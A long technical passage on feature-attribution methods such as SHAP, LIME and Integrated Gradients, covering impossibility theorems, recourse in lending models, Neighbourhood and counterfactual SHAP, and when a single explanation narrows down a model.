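Kernel SHAP uses few values of a component, as another example from Han and colleagues shows. Let one component be $\sin(10\pi x_1)$ and let $x_1=0.6$. The component is zero at both 0.6 and the baseline of 0, so masking the feature never changes the output and its attribution is zero, even though the slope at 0.6 is about 31. Zero is the correct difference between the component's values at these two points, but Han and colleagues describe the result as a failure to recover the model because masking cannot reveal the frequency of the sine.

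Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the smallest worst-case error that any model in $G$ could achieve over all inputs. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation's error is largest and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it. This input may be far from $x$, so the theorem does not show that any particular method is inaccurate near $x$.

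They illustrate the theorem with a neural network trained on the same life-expectancy data. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change little. When they set the features to zero, Kernel SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods did best. When they added normal noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did better on the kind of change it is based on.

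### Shapley values with neighbouring baselines

Some users do want an explanation that describes how the model behaves near $x$. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, begin with a function that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. Both features are standard normal, and $x_2$ is 2 at every point being explained. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is 3.75 everywhere to the right of zero and −3.75 everywhere to the left. LIME's attribution is also constant on each side. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had expected $x_1$ to matter more near the jump at $x_1 = 0$.

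Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares $x$ with similar cases instead of the whole population. The algorithm they give for Kernel SHAP weights each background case $x^{(k)}$ by its distance $D$ from $x$:

$$v_\sigma(S)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,f\big(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{-D(x,x^{(k)})^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The Shapley formula then works as before, and the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the weighted average output of the neighbours. A very large bandwidth $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP values. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the attributions tend to zero, because $x$ is compared with points almost identical to it.

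Neighbourhood SHAP is close to local in the second sense. For the step-and-square function at $(0.6,\,0.5)$ with $\sigma=0.1$, it attributes 0.079 to $x_1$. Adding 1 to the function for $x_1$ in $[0,\,0.3]$ lowers this by about 0.00001, while the same change lowers the ordinary SHAP attribution by 0.3. At $x_1=0.9$ the neighbourhood SHAP attribution is practically zero, because almost all the weight lies on cases on the same side of the jump.

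This locality comes at the cost of recovery. For an additive function, the attribution to feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the neighbours. That average moves with $x$, so it is no longer a constant. With a standard normal feature that is independent of the others, a linear component $w_jx_j$ receives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}\,w_jx_j,$$

which is a ninth of the SHAP value when $\sigma=0.5$. If the data are uniform and $x_j$ is far from the edges, the component receives almost nothing however large $w_j$ is, because neighbours above and below $x_j$ cancel. When features are dependent, the average can also change with the other coordinates of $x$, so plotting the attributions against $x_j$ need not give a single curve.

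Neighbourhood SHAP measures whether a feature makes the output higher or lower than it is for similar cases, not the slope of the function. In the example, $x_2$ receives −0.005 although the slope of the square at 0.5 is 1. The attribution is negative because the square curves upwards, so its value at 0.5 is slightly below its average over nearby points.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show how this can reverse an explanation. They explain a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, well above the median of 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. They conclude that warmth generally increases rentals but reduces them on very hot days. The correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days with temperatures within 0.05 of 0.82.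 This is weak support for a reversal, and curvature could also make a neighbourhood attribution negative.

There is better evidence for another advantage, that neighbours produce more realistic hybrids. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish real cases from hybrids, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the bandwidth was small. They then built a model that predicted reoffending from race on realistic inputs but from an unrelated column on inputs that looked artificial. For ten people, the unrelated column had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP attributions, and race received a larger share than with Kernel SHAP.

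Neighbourhood SHAP also needs a distance measure and a bandwidth, and its estimates become noisy where there are few neighbours. Meaningful distances are hard to define when there are many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which requires no further model evaluations because only the weights change. They present the method as a complement to SHAP, since a feature with no effect among similar cases may still explain why $x$ differs from the population.

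The general definition differs from the algorithm above because it measures distance only in the unfixed features. When features are correlated, it can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores. Let $f=x_1$, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, and let both be standard normal. At $(1,1)$ with $\sigma=1$, the definition gives $x_1$ a value of 0.267 and $x_2$ a value of −0.067, while the algorithm gives $x_2$ zero. Reducing $\sigma$ does not help, because both values shrink and the magnitude of $x_2$'s value approaches a third of $x_1$'s.

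They also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP values of points near $x$. This helps when a feature such as body weight is measured with error, but it does not make SHAP local in the second sense. Each value in the average still compares a point with the whole population, so adding 1 on $[0,\,0.3]$ would again lower the attribution at 0.6 by about 0.3 if the bandwidth is small.

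## Inferring the model's response to a change from an attribution

Interventional SHAP values depend largely on the model's outputs far from the explained point, yet people often use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. According to the *SHAP reference* in the software vendor DataRobot's manual, SHAP values show both a feature's importance and "the direction of the relationship (positive or negative)". An applicant who reads that her income lowered her score by six points will probably conclude that earning more would raise it.

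The sign of a SHAP value does not show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output, even in a linear model. If a loan score adds 0.2 points per thousand of income and the average income is 50,000, income gets −6 for someone who earns 20,000 and +6 for someone who earns 80,000, although a higher income would raise both scores. In a linear model, the slope can still be found by dividing the attribution by the distance from the average, since −6 divided by −30 is 0.2. For non-linear functions, that division can give the wrong answer, and a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) shows that no other calculation based on the attribution alone has a better guarantee than guessing.

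### Opposite slopes with the same attribution

Suppose a model has one feature $t$, we explain its prediction at $x=0.1$, and the baseline is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Consider two possible functions for the model. Both return 0.1 outside the interval $[-0.1,\,0.3]$, but inside it one returns $t$ and the other returns $0.2-t$.

| Output on $[-0.1,\,0.3]$ | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Attribution | Output at 0.2 |
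|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $0.2-t$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution equals the prediction minus the average output. Each function averages 0.1 on the interval and equals 0.1 outside it, so its overall average is 0.1 and the attribution is zero in every row. Yet raising $t$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of −1 also gives zero for all three functions, provided they are continuous.

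As written, the first two functions jump at the ends of the interval, but short linear pieces just outside it remove the jumps. In the first function, one piece of length 0.01 falls from 0.3 to 0.1 on the right, and another falls from 0.1 to −0.1 on the left. The right-hand piece lies above 0.1 by as much as the left-hand piece lies below it, so the average does not change and the attribution stays exactly zero. The same change, mirrored, works for the second function. A small neural network can compute both functions.

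The same ambiguity arises when the attributions are not zero. If both functions return −0.525 instead of 0.1 outside the interval, their average output falls to −0.4 and both attributions become 0.5. A large positive attribution is therefore as compatible with a falling function as with a rising one.

### What the theorem assumes

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that are complete and coordinate-wise. For an additive function, a coordinate-wise method gives each feature the attribution it would get if that feature's component were the whole function. If the method is also complete, this attribution must be the component's value at $x$ minus its average over the baseline, which is what interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients return. Conversely, a complete method that recovers every additive function in this way is coordinate-wise. So the property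 that makes recovery possible is also a premise of the theorem. The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete.

The baseline must also have some mass outside the window of interest, the range of feature values the question is about. If the question is how a score responds to an income change of up to 5,000, the window is narrow and most of the population lies outside it. The model's outputs for those people affect the attribution but not the answer. A baseline that is a single reference point must lie outside the window.

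A baseline inside the window can help. With the single baseline 0, the rising function above gets an attribution of 0.1 and the falling one gets −0.1, so the sign shows whether the function rises or falls. But a baseline spread evenly over $[-0.1,\,0.3]$ again gives both functions an attribution of zero, because the outputs on either side of 0.1 cancel.

The remaining premise is that the class of possible models contains enough piecewise linear functions. For either behaviour inside the window, the class must include functions with different output levels outside it. Neural networks easily satisfy this, as do additive models with flexible curves. Linear models do not, because their slope inside the window determines their slope everywhere.

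### The proof

Choose two behaviours inside the window, such as rising and falling, with the same output at $x$. Let $p$ be the share of the baseline outside the window, and let $I$ be what the outputs inside the window contribute to the average. If the function takes the constant value $c$ outside, its attribution is

$$\phi=f(x)-I-p\,c.$$

Since $p$ is greater than zero, we can produce any attribution $\phi^*$ by setting $c=(f(x)-I-\phi^*)/p$. We do this once for the rising behaviour and once for the falling one, with the same $\phi^*$. The linear pieces that make the functions continuous change the averages slightly, so we adjust $c$ slightly to compensate. For a model with more features, we add the same components for the other features to both functions. Because the method is coordinate-wise, those features receive the same attributions in both. The two models then give the same prediction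 at $x$ and the same attribution for every feature.

A test is any rule that takes this list and answers "rising" or "falling", possibly with the help of a coin. Suppose it answers "rising" with probability $q$ when it receives the list that both models share. It is then right about the rising model with probability $q$ and right about the falling one with probability $1-q$. Let $s_{\text{up}}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models in the class, and $s_{\text{down}}$ the lowest over all falling ones. Then

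$$s_{\text{up}}+s_{\text{down}}\le q+(1-q)=1.$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" with probability $q$ achieves a sum of exactly 1, and no test based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

This does not contradict the recovery theorem, since every attribution in the construction correctly gives the component's height at $x$ minus its average height. The slope is a separate property, and the theorem concerns a reader who has the explanation of only one prediction.

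### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know whether changing a feature would improve the model's output, as when an applicant asks whether she should pay off a loan. Answering her means distinguishing the rising function from the falling one. The second is finding out whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. This means distinguishing the rising function from the constant one, and again all the attributions can agree.

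Experiments on eight tabular and image datasets tested whether the problem also arises in models trained on real data. For each dataset, a neural network was trained ten times, and its predictions for twenty test examples were explained with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. For both tasks, the experiments compared the answers suggested by the attributions with the network's actual responses to changes in its input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing.

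The theorem does not cover those three methods. For a very small change, the gradient gives the right direction whenever it exists and is not zero. For larger changes, it can also fail. For example, the rising function has gradient 1 at 0.1, but raising $t$ by 0.3 takes it past the end of the interval, where the output is back at 0.1.

Twenty examples per dataset is a small sample, though retraining each network ten times makes it less likely that the results come from one unlucky training run. The experiments also cannot show how common the failures are in other kinds of model, such as the boosted trees that lenders often use.

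### An average-case result

A worst-case theorem leaves open how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with functions of the form

$$f(t)=a\,t^n-t,$$

for which they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign with probability between one quarter and one half. The proof requires a baseline with mean zero, although the proposition does not state this condition.

The error rate can get so high when $n$ is odd, because then $f(-t)=-f(t)$. With a baseline that is symmetric around zero, the average output is zero and the attribution at $x$ is $f(x)$. The points $x$ and $-x$ then receive attributions of opposite sign although the slope is the same at both, so the sign is wrong at one of the two. For $t^3-t$, the slope at 0.3 and at −0.3 is −0.73, but the attributions are −0.273 and +0.273. If $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the sign is wrong exactly half the time.

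The position of the baseline can determine whether an attribution has the same sign as the slope. For $f(t)=-t$ and a baseline with mean zero, the attribution is $-x$, which has the wrong sign for every negative $x$. If the baseline is the single point −1, the attribution is $-(x+1)$, which is negative, like the slope, for every $x$ above −1.

A reader could also account for which side of the baseline $x$ is on, as with income in the linear model, by dividing the attribution by $x$. For $t^3-t$ this gives $x^2-1$, which is negative throughout $(-1,1)$, but the true slope is positive once $|x|$ exceeds 0.577. For $x$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, this reader gets the sign of the slope wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader who uses the attribution's sign alone. For $t^9-t$ the error rate falls to 24%. Accounting for the side of the baseline therefore removes some of the average-case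 error, but much of it remains.

### Are trained models this irregular?

The construction joins a gentle slope to a sudden change just outside the window, and one might object that training rarely produces such functions. If we are willing to assume more about the model, attributions do permit some conclusions. Suppose the slope of a component changes by at most $K$ per unit and the baseline is a single point $x'_j$. Then

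$$\big|\phi_j-f_j'(x_j)\,(x_j-x'_j)\big|\le \tfrac12K\,(x_j-x'_j)^2.$$

When $K=1$ and the baseline is half a unit away, any attribution with absolute value above 0.125 determines the sign of the slope. This bound does not apply to the continuous version of the rising function, because its slope switches abruptly from 1 to −20.

Knowing that a component never changes direction also helps, but how much depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a single point below $x_j$, a positive attribution rules out a falling component. This inference fails if the baseline is a distribution. For example, with a baseline uniform on $[-1,1]$, $e^{5t}$ and $e^{-5t}$ both have an average of 14.8, so both receive large negative attributions at $t=0.1$, although one always rises and the other always falls.

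*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examines lending models and the short lists of reasons that American lenders send to people they reject. One of the models, an ensemble of boosted trees, rejected an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 and would have approved her only if her income had been at least 581 lower. Another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%, and approval became possible again only below about 50%. A single attribution score for income or credit use could hardly have conveyed either pattern.

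Cheon and colleagues also counted how often explanations pointed to a change that would work. They listed the four features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores for each rejected applicant and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. These are the results for a dataset of 5,842 people from the credit-scoring company FICO:

| Share of rejected applicants | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
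|---|---|---|
| no possible change leads to approval | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| changing one feature is enough | 41.0% | 25.3% |
| only changing several features works | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| SHAP lists a feature that works | 22.7% | 17.7% |
| LIME lists a feature that works | 7.3% | 6.8% |

The highest rate any list could have reached was 41.0% for the logistic regression and 25.3% for the trees, so SHAP found a useful feature for more than half of the people who had one. On a smaller German dataset, 74.2% of the people the logistic regression rejected could have changed the outcome through a single feature, but SHAP listed such a feature for none of them. A person can change only 9 of the dataset's 36 features. After the researchers excluded the others, SHAP listed a useful feature in 34.9% of cases.

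These failures occur when nobody can change the feature, when no change would reverse the prediction, or when the change is too small to move an applicant over the threshold. Even a method that gave every slope correctly would have all three problems. The failures do not test the theorem, because opposite slopes cannot explain them in a logistic regression, which always responds to a feature in the same direction.

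Some practitioners consider such criticism too demanding. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods until what they measure is perfectly defined. The objection is reasonable where a method's aim is vague. But the theorem also applies to interventional SHAP in an additive function, where we know exactly what the method measures. The problem is using the attribution to infer something else, such as how the model responds to a change.

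### Attributions as answers to a contrast

SHAP compares the explained point with a baseline and was never meant to measure a slope. A feature can count in someone's favour in that comparison whatever would happen if it changed. Defending SHAP on these grounds means accepting the theorem and rejecting the use many people make of attributions, which is to infer how the model would respond to a change.

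In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) choose the baseline to suit the question. A rejected applicant probably wants to know what distinguishes her from similar people whom the model accepted, so they replace the whole population as the baseline with counterfactual points, which are cases close to the applicant that received the other decision. In one example, a feature seems to protect the applicant against rejection when she is compared with the training data, but contributes to the rejection when she is compared with similar accepted customers.

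Even with a better baseline, Shapley values don't show the direction in which a feature needs to change. Two applicants can have nearly the same Shapley values although one needs to increase a feature and the other needs to decrease it. CF-SHAP therefore also reports, for each feature, the sign of the difference between its average among the counterfactual points and its value at $x$.

The rising and falling functions show why this addition is necessary. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an output of at least 0.15, and the baseline is uniform over all approved values of $t$. These run from 0.15 to 0.3 for the rising function and from −0.1 to 0.05 for the falling one. The average output over the baseline is 0.225 in both cases, so both attributions are −0.125 and still do not distinguish the functions. The added signs are plus for the rising function and minus for the falling one, correctly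 indicating that $t$ should be raised in the first case and lowered in the second.

In tests with tree ensembles on three public datasets, CF-SHAP did better than other versions of SHAP on a score for how well an explanation helps a person reverse a decision. Albini and colleagues devised this score. It relies on assumptions about how people act on explanations, and they do not claim to have solved that problem. The added signs come from a search for inputs that receive a different decision, and anyone who can run that search could give the applicant those inputs directly.

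### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly at the relevant inputs. They found that this approach can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods. For the rising and falling functions, one additional output at $t=0.2$ is enough to determine whether an increase of 0.1 helps.

Testing a whole range of changes takes more queries than testing a single change, but still relatively few. Suppose a model's output differs noticeably from $f(x)$ on at least 5% of the window. The probability that 100 random values from the window all miss this region is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Testing ten features this way requires 1,000 model outputs, whereas exact interventional SHAP with 100 background cases can require more than 100,000. The sample could still miss a region much smaller than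 5% of the window, so whether 100 values are enough depends on how small a region matters to the person asking.

The responsiveness score of Cheon and colleagues applies this idea to recourse. It is the share of all possible changes to one feature that lead to the desired decision. For example, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always works, and her age scores 0 because she cannot change it. If a feature has too many possible values to try them all, the researchers sample 500. If none of the 500 works, they can conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would.

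By construction, changing any one feature this method lists can change the decision, so its perfect results in the experiments only confirm that it works as designed. The more useful finding is that many people should not receive such a list, because nothing they can do would change the decision or because they would have to change several features at once. Scores for single features cannot show which combination of changes would work, and trying every combination quickly takes too much computation.

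Direct queries also require access to the model, which a bank has but its applicants usually do not. Like interventional SHAP, these queries can produce unrealistic inputs, because they change one feature and keep the others fixed. Cheon and colleagues reduce this problem with explicit constraints, such as making an applicant's age rise with the length of her account history.

### Neighbouring impossibility results

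Methods that the theorem does not cover face a different limit. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, in general, no single attribution method can give attributions that both point towards a change that helps the person and stay similar when $x$ changes slightly. It gives counterexamples for LIME and SmoothGrad as well as for SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

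Suppose a bank approves applicants with $t\le-1$ or $t\ge1$, and nobody can change $t$ by more than 1. An applicant at 0.01 can get approved only by increasing $t$, and one at −0.01 only by decreasing it. At 0 either direction works, so the attribution there should not be zero. An attribution whose sign gives the right direction must therefore jump near 0, even though the applicants there are almost identical. Fokkema and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, returning a set of attributions, which at 0 could contain both directions.

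In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not whether the attributions add up to the prediction. They write that the ranking of a collinear pair is a coin flip, and they propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble. The rising and falling functions have only one feature, so collinearity cannot explain their identical attributions. Both attributions are zero, and averaging zeros would not tell the functions apart.

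Günther and colleagues cite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence for a broader conjecture, that a function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple.

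## When one explanation narrows down the model

To turn this conjecture into theorems, Günther and colleagues first had to define a useful explanation. Their definition compares what a reader could know about the model before and after receiving it. Beforehand, the reader knows the prediction $f(x_0)$ and perhaps something general about the model, for example that it is linear or that it is a decision tree. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all functions that fit this general knowledge. The prediction and the explanation then narrow it down in two steps:

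$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$
$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: g\text{ has the same explanation at }x_0\text{ as }f\}.$$

If the two sets are equal, the explanation is trivial. Repeating $f(x_0)$ is trivial, and so is any explanation that depends only on the data, such as naming the applicant's largest feature value.

An explanation can also rule out some functions without narrowing down the model much. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at $x_0$ excludes only trees with a split exactly at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ has strictly lower Rademacher complexity than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.

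### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw $n$ cases from the data and toss a fair coin for each, which gives it a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Then choose the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average the agreement over many such draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Big].$$

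With two cases and outputs between $-1$ and 1, a set with a single function has complexity 0, because its outputs agree with a coin as often as they disagree. For the set of all constant functions, the best score is 1 if both coins land the same way and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is 0.5. The set of all functions can match any labels, so its complexity is 1. With 100 cases, the complexity of the set of constant functions falls to 0.08, but the set of all functions still has complexity 1. For linear models with bounded weights, *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

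A one-feature model shows how an explanation can lower the complexity. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$, let the output at $x_0=0$ be 0.2, and suppose the reader knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between $-0.5$ and 0.5. With $n=1$, the best line scores $0.2\,\sigma+0.5\,|x|$, which averages 0.25. The gradient at 0 gives the slope, which leaves only one possible line, so the complexity drops from 0.25 to 0.

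Now suppose the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within 0.001 of such a line. The complexity given the prediction is 0.252, and learning the gradient does not reduce it, because a tiny ripple at 0 can have any slope without affecting the output anywhere else. The gradient, which was informative for lines, is no longer informative once the model can have ripples too small to see on a graph.

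### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove results of this type for gradients, interventional SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that $x_0$ satisfies, such as "income above 60,000 and age between 30 and 50". It comes with a precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as $x_0$. A counterfactual is an input that gets the other decision.

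| Explanation | What the reader knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear with bounded coefficients | yes |
| Gradient | differentiable and close to a linear function | no |
| Gradient | differentiable | no |
| Gradient | differentiable, with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes | yes |
| SHAP | decision tree of any depth | no |
| SHAP | decision tree of limited depth | yes, for large enough $n$ |
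| SHAP | additive, each component a tree of any depth | no |
| Anchor | decision tree | with limited depth, yes for large enough $n$; with any depth, only if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | only if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one |

The table classifies cases by what the reader knows about the model, not by how complicated the model is. Even if the model happens to be a straight line, its gradient is not informative to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable.

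The negative results for gradients all follow from changing a function in a tiny ball around $x_0$, which can produce any gradient there and misses all the sampled cases. A limit on the slope alone does not prevent this, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to $x_0$. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the gradient does constrain the outputs nearby:

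$$\big|g(x)-g(x_0)-\nabla g(x_0)\cdot(x-x_0)\big|\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2 .$$

SHAP values depend on outputs far from $x_0$, so a change in a small ball is not enough. By completeness, they determine the model's average output, which is $f(x_0)$ minus their sum. For trees of limited depth, knowing this average makes the explanation informative. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. Matching some random labels takes all of these leaves, so the tree cannot vary elsewhere and must have a particular average. If that average differs from the one determined by the SHAP values, no tree in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ can match the labels. A tree of unlimited depth can always add leaves to match the labels and correct the average elsewhere.

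### Additive functions with deep-tree components

Additive functions are the best case for SHAP, since the recovery theorem shows that each attribution is exactly the component's value minus its average. Günther and colleagues call these functions the prime example of a class on which SHAP should count as successful. Yet one SHAP explanation is not informative if the components can be decision trees of any depth, which for a single feature are step functions with any number of steps.

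For example, suppose both features are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the model is the sum of two components, one for each feature. Each component is 0.5 when its feature is above 0.5 and $-0.5$ when it is below. At $(0.7,\,0.7)$ the prediction is 1 and both SHAP values are 0.5. If we draw 1,000 cases and label each by a coin toss, we can build another additive function that matches all 1,000 labels and has the same prediction and SHAP values at $(0.7,\,0.7)$.

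Because the features are continuous, no two cases share a value, and none has the value 0.7. We put a narrow interval around each case's value of each feature. On a case's intervals, we set both components to 0.5 if its label is $+1$ and to $-0.5$ if its label is $-1$. The output at each case then equals its label. Every output lies between $-1$ and 1 because each component stays between $-0.5$ and 0.5.

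If the intervals together cover at most 0.0001 of the feature's range, they change each component's average by at most 0.0001, and shifting the original threshold by about the same amount restores the average. Each component then has its original value at 0.7 and its original average, so the prediction and both SHAP values are unchanged.

The intervals can be as narrow as we like, so the construction works for any number of cases and any labels. Therefore $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ has complexity 1, the maximum. Since $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ contains $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, it also has complexity 1, so the explanation has not reduced the complexity.

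Almost the same argument works for every function in the class except the constants $1$ and $-1$, whose average determines the whole function. The range of one component may first need to be widened so that the components' highest values sum to $1$ and their lowest values sum to $-1$. The proof in the first version of the paper by Günther and colleagues changes only the first component, which can take the output outside the allowed range at other combinations of feature values. Changing every component avoids this.

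The SHAP values in this construction are correct, but they give the height of each curve at only one value. A curve with unlimited steps can have any height at the other values.

### Data on a diagonal

Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for a class of very simple functions. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so that all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. They divide the square into a grid and consider functions that are constant on each cell and average to zero over the data.

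With three rows and three columns, each feature can be low, medium or high. Suppose the outputs for the real cases are $-0.4$ when both features are low, $-0.2$ when both are medium and 0.6 when both are high. To explain a high case, interventional SHAP also uses the outputs for four combinations that never occur. These are some possible results:

| Outputs when only the first feature is high | Outputs when only the second feature is high | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
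|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.967 | −0.367 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.967 |

All four models give the same output as one another for every real case. Whatever the outputs for real cases are, we can choose the outputs for impossible combinations to produce the SHAP values in any row. The SHAP values therefore give us no information about how the model treats other real cases. Observational SHAP doesn't help here either, because its explanation is trivial. It gives each feature 0.3 for every function in the class with this prediction.

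SHAP is informative for functions on a known grid if the data fill the whole space and the average is not known in advance. The proof requires at least one sampled case in every cell except the one containing $x_0$. For ten features with ten intervals each, that is about ten billion cases.

### Fifty explanations of a smooth additive function

Further explanations add more heights on each curve. How much they reveal depends on what the curve can do between the explained values.

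Suppose that $f$ is additive, that every feature lies in $[0,1]$, and that no component has a slope steeper than $L$. Request SHAP explanations at $m$ points where each feature takes the evenly spaced values

$$\frac{1}{2m},\ \frac{3}{2m},\ \dots,\ \frac{2m-1}{2m}.$$

Every possible value is then within $1/(2m)$ of an explained one. A component can change by at most $L/(2m)$ over that distance, so the explanations determine every centred component to within $L/(2m)$. For $L=1$ and $m=50$, this bound is 0.01.

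The same 50 explanations work for all features, because each explanation contains a value for every feature. They also predict the model's output to within 0.1 at any input, including combinations of values that no explanation covered. Completeness gives the average output, and each of the ten components added to it has an error of at most 0.01.

Real applicants are unevenly spaced. Among 50 values drawn uniformly at random, the largest gap averages about 0.09, compared with 0.02 for evenly spaced values. The error in the middle of a 0.09 gap can reach about 0.045.

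Additivity matters here as much as smoothness. If all features could interact, an explained point would help only with inputs close to it in every feature. Covering ten features with 50 values each would then take about $10^{17}$ points.

Without a limit on the slope, the 50 explanations fix each component at only 50 values. The next applicant almost certainly has new values, where the components can take any height their range allows. Günther and colleagues write that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, which is true for constructions like the one above. In general, though, explanations that are uninformative alone can be informative together, just as an encrypted message can be read when combined with its key.

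The negative results also assume continuous features. But features such as age in years or the number of open accounts take only a few dozen values, and many applicants share each one. If the model is additive, an explanation for one 40-year-old gives the exact age attribution for every other 40-year-old, no matter how many steps the age curve has.

### Declared simplicity and stable explanations

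One of two remedies Günther and colleagues suggest is for the developer to declare that the model belongs to a simple class, for instance by stating the maximum depth of a tree or a limit on how fast the slope changes. This shrinks $\mathcal F$, so the same explanation may become informative.

The developer can also add a guarantee to the explanation itself. Günther and colleagues call an explanation $\mathcal E$ locally stable, with radius $r$ and constant $\delta$, if

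$$\|\mathcal E(f,x)-\mathcal E(f,y)\|\le\delta\,\|x-y\|$$

for all points $x$ and $y$ within distance $r$ of $x_0$. The reader receives the explanation together with $r$ and $\delta$. For gradients, this guarantee limits how fast the slope changes inside the ball, so the earlier inequality holds there with $\delta$ in place of $\beta$. With $r=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, extrapolating linearly from $x_0$ gives the output anywhere in the ball to within 0.005. Stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, and ordinary gradients are not.

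Günther and colleagues prove this only for gradients, but stability would help with SHAP too. SHAP values of an additive function change wherever one of its components changes. If the components are step functions, stable SHAP values in a ball mean that no step lies inside it and the output is constant there. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that no threshold lies within two years of her age or within 3,000 of her income. For trees, the bank can check this from the splits, but for a neural network it would need a proof that covers every point in the ball.

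Some anchors and counterfactuals are informative whatever the model class because they also guarantee something about a whole region. If a rule has no exceptions, every case that satisfies it gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest input with the other decision, every closer input gets the same decision as $x_0$. But practical algorithms search near $x_0$ for an input with the other decision, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual can still be informative if the model's slope has a known limit $L$ and the explanation includes the model's output at the counterfactual. If that output is 0.3 and $L=2$, all inputs within 0.15 of the counterfactual get the same decision as it does.

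In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) also use regions rather than single points. Their method, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where the features have similar importance and derives a case's attributions from its region. They were addressing a different problem, which is that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. Whether a regional attribution is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense would depend on what it guarantees about every case in the region.

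### Is informativeness the right test?

People usually want a local explanation to give the reasons for one decision, and may not care about reconstructing the model. Günther and colleagues consider this objection and reply that explanation algorithms themselves evaluate the model at other inputs. The outputs there influence the explanation, so the explanation must limit what those outputs can be. They also doubt that anyone can judge an algorithm's quality by considering each explanation in isolation.

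Their reply shows that the test applies to local explanations, but it does not matter for some readers' questions. For example, an applicant may want to know which of her features lowered her score most compared with the average applicant's. For an additive model, SHAP answers this correctly even if the components are deep trees, but the answer does not apply to an applicant with slightly different values.

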